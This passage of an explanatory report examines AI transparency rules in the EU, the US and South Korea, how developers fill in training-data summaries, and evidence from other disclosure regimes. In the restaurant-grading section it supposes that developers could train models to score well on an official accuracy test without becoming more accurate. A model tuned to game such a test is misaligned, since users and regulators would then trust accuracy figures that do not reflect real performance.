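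Developers of open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk under the Act. The exemption is based on the assumption that outsiders can examine an open model themselves. Outsiders can test its accuracy, but testing takes time and expertise, and people using an app built on the model may never hear the results.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the July 2026 amendments did not suspend or defer any of these duties for general-purpose models.

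### The date in the training-data summary

Article 53 also requires a public summary of the content used for training, which includes information a user could apply to an answer. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has a field for the month and year in which the developer last collected training data. The developer must also indicate whether it continues to train the model on new data after that date.

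This date marks the end of data collection, which can be later than the reliable cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correct entry would be July 2025, and a user who mistook that for the reliable cutoff would trust the model too much about events in the six months before it.

The gap could be larger for other models, because the template covers every stage of training. Suppose a developer stops collecting web pages in January but collects people's ratings of the model's replies until August. The latest date in the template would be August, although the ratings may contain almost no news. A second field for the reliable cutoff would solve this, provided the developer had tested that cutoff. The template also requires developers to state the period over which their own software collected web pages. They must name and link to each large public dataset they used or, if no link is available, describe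 it and give approximate collection dates if known. Few users would read all of these entries, but those who did could better judge how recent most of the text is.

The summary leaves out pages that a chatbot fetches while answering, unless the model learns from them. It also gives the amount of text only in three bands, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. These choices suit the template's stated purposes, which are mainly to help copyright holders, researchers, companies building on the model and people whose data developers have used. The Commission mentions consumer rights, but not the need to judge whether an answer is true.

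Developers must publish the summary by the time they release a model in the EU, in a clearly visible place on their website and alongside the model wherever they distribute it. Further training may require an update, normally every six months. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office could start enforcing the duty on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

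### American and South Korean rules

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. Developers must post a summary of their training data that gives the collection period and notes if collection is continuing. The start date is a useful addition, but here too the model's knowledge may become unreliable before the end date.

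SB 53, which took effect on the same day, covers the most powerful models. For each new model, the developer must publish a report listing its release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. The largest companies must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A wrong dose for one patient falls far below that threshold. The list of languages could mislead users who assume the model works equally well in all of them, since Rathi and colleagues found that a model's confident answers can be wrong much more often in one language than in another.

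Federal purchasing rules deal with truthfulness more directly. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's memo M-26-04 told agencies to obtain from sellers at least an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guides for end users; and a way for those users to report bad output. The memo doesn't set a maximum error rate or a common test of factual accuracy, so an agency comparing two models may face the same incompatible figures as everyone else.

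HTI-1, the health department's 2024 rule for certified health-record software, came closest of the American rules to what a user needs. It covered tools that predict things such as a patient's risk of sepsis. From January 1, 2025, makers had to let clinicians see 31 items about each tool they supplied, including its intended use, uses to avoid, its test results and how often the maker updated it. Makers could mark some items as unavailable, including tests on data from outside the original source, which are often the best evidence of how a tool will perform in a new hospital. In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements, arguing that they burdened makers. A hospital would need to check whether that proposal has become final before relying on the list.

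South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, though the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing fines. Companies offering generative AI must tell users in advance that the service uses it, and must label its output. For "high-impact" systems, a category similar to the EU's high-risk one, they must also be able to explain the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. An ordinary Korean user therefore sees much the same notice as a European one, with the same weakness.

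### How well developers fill in the forms

Large developers mostly ignored the EU's training-summary duty for months after it began. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's latest models. Blankvoort and Pandit (2026), of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported the same of major developers more than six months after the template came out. The Lab had found 39 summaries by August 7, 2026, five days after enforcement began, and 80 by early December, according to its *GPAI Training Transparency*. The timing suggests that the threat of fines helped, but the count may also have risen because developers released many new models in those months and the Lab kept searching.

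The Lab grades each summary on transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and accurate) and usefulness (whether the people it is meant for can understand it and act on it). Of the 64 summaries graded by December, seven got the top mark for usefulness, all from smaller developers, and 27 got D+ or lower. Every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic got D+.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
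|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

When the Lab evaluated Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 on August 4, it gave 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness. It found that the summary named no dataset except Common Crawl, the archive of web pages, and didn't list the services that supplied user data or the models that generated synthetic data. The section on scraped pages got 24% for usefulness, but the general section, which asks for the latest collection date, got 78%. The poor overall grade therefore mostly reflects a lack of information that copyright holders and people exercising data rights would need. The summary is more useful to someone who wants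 to know how recent the model's information is, but even a top grade wouldn't mean that a summary helps anyone judge an answer.

Some of the faults do affect users. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's phrase "some data was collected up to" a given date, which leaves open whether other data is newer. Most developers that used Common Crawl also didn't state which release they used. Cheng and colleagues traced a model's outdated knowledge of Wikipedia to old copies of pages in Common Crawl. Outsiders can't easily repeat that kind of investigation without knowing the release date.

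The Lab also had great trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation, and the Lab found some other companies' pages almost by accident. People who don't know the summaries exist are therefore unlikely to find them.

Other summaries may not exist. In December the Lab listed 46 models that it believed needed a summary but for which it had found none. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-OSS, the family that includes gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic has published three different cutoff dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and gpt-oss-120b's knowledge seemed to run out about ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff. The Lab calls its list preliminary, and a developer may have a legal reason not to publish a separate summary, for example if one model is a minor variation on another.

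Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish a wider measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards a company one point for each of 100 items of information it discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects this has. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had also changed many of the items. Companies had run many evaluations of their main models but often described their methods in too little detail for outsiders to make much use of the results.

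The index is better at showing what researchers and regulators can find out, and its points don't measure how useful a disclosure is to someone reading an answer. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows the company earning three of the first 18 points, all of which concern training data. Anthropic got no point for the mix of languages in its data, which it called proprietary, though it said it publishes test results by language. A Swahili speaker would learn more from those results than from reading that, say, 0.1% of the training text was in Swahili.

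Voluntary reports sometimes come closer to what users need than anything the laws require. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) describes how the company asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects, without web search, and counted right, wrong and declined answers. The model got more right than Claude Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong. The page is public and written in plain language, but it gives no error rate, overall or by subject, so readers can't use it to decide whether to check an answer about chemistry, for example.

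### What happened when other industries had to disclose

People who want a simple label often use restaurant hygiene grades as their model. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C in 1998. The grade comes from a public inspector, not the restaurant, and customers can read it in a second at the door while deciding whether to go in. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers became more responsive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%.

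The last result has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that a salmonella outbreak had increased illness in southern California before the grades began. Much of the later fall happened because the outbreak ended, and the study found no good evidence that grading had made people healthier. Restaurants may have improved what inspectors scored without much affecting the causes of illness. AI developers could respond to a mandatory accuracy grade in the same way, by training models to do well on the official test.

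A single grade also suits restaurants better than chatbots. A restaurant's customers share a kitchen, so the grade applies about equally to all of them, whereas a chatbot's accuracy can vary by topic. In the earlier example, the model was right about 95% of geography claims and 65% of dose claims. On the Los Angeles scale, where 90 points earn an A and 80 a B, its overall accuracy of 80% would earn a B, which would understate its accuracy on geography and greatly overstate it on doses.

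Long notices work less well because most people skip or skim them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a fictitious social network. Three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, which would have taken about half an hour to read, and the rest spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Nearly all missed a clause in the terms of service requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment. Ordinary users are unlikely to read a system card of more than a hundred pages any more carefully, however good its contents.

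Even a short disclosure that people read and believe can fail to change what they do. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, studied advisers who admitted they would profit if people followed their advice. People trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it. They felt that refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest, or that they ought to help now that they knew what the adviser wanted. The effect was smaller when someone else made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

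A chatbot's user usually decides in private, so this pressure is probably weaker than in a doctor's office. The result matters mainly for how lawmakers judge whether a notice works. If a law required a notice and surveys then showed that users trusted chatbots less, lawmakers might conclude that it was working, even if users still accepted the same claims. Jones and colleagues found a similar gap between trust and behavior without any conflict of interest. Students rated an unhelpful adviser as unreliable, but most still took its advice on the last question. A test of a mandatory notice therefore has to measure which claims people accept.

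### Experts as the real readers

Defenders of detailed disclosure can reply that ordinary users were never meant to read it. Journalists, researchers, regulators and professional buyers can read the documents and pass on what matters. For example, one reporter compared archived web pages and revealed that GPT-6 Astra's published hallucination rate had changed twice. The AI Accountability Lab has turned dozens of obscure documents into letter grades.

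An expert reader can also save other people much effort. In the earlier example, accuracy figures for each subject cut the total loss on 1,000 claims from 800 to 600. A hospital pharmacist who read those figures could tell 50 nurses to check every dose, and each nurse would get the same reduction in loss without reading the figures. Article 13 should work roughly this way, with the hospital, as deployer, receiving the figures and setting the rules for its staff.

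The argument is weaker for someone using a chatbot at home, because nobody has the job of reading for them, as a pharmacist does. Economists have suggested that a few careful shoppers might protect everyone else by refusing bad terms, which would push companies to improve them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tested this in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), using the browsing records of about 48,000 visitors to 90 software companies' websites. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, probably too few to influence the companies. At that rate, a chatbot with a billion users might have a million or more careful readers, but they would still account for a tiny share of its revenue.

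Experts also can't pass on information they don't have. The AI Office can demand a developer's test results, but confidentiality rules limit what it can tell the public. Researchers can read a published system card, but the Transparency Index found that such documents often don't describe the tests well enough to interpret them. An expert's interests may also differ from a user's. For example, the Lab gives a developer a better grade for naming the websites it scraped, which is important to a newspaper that wants to be paid but almost irrelevant to someone deciding whether to believe a model's answer about a dose.

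Assessments of a model can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A grade or newspaper article about the first may still be the top search result when users are talking to the second, and Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven developers they checked named the exact version behind its chatbot. An expert's advice reaches the right user at the right time only if it appears in the product, attached to the version and kind of question it applies to, and the laws leave that step to the developer.
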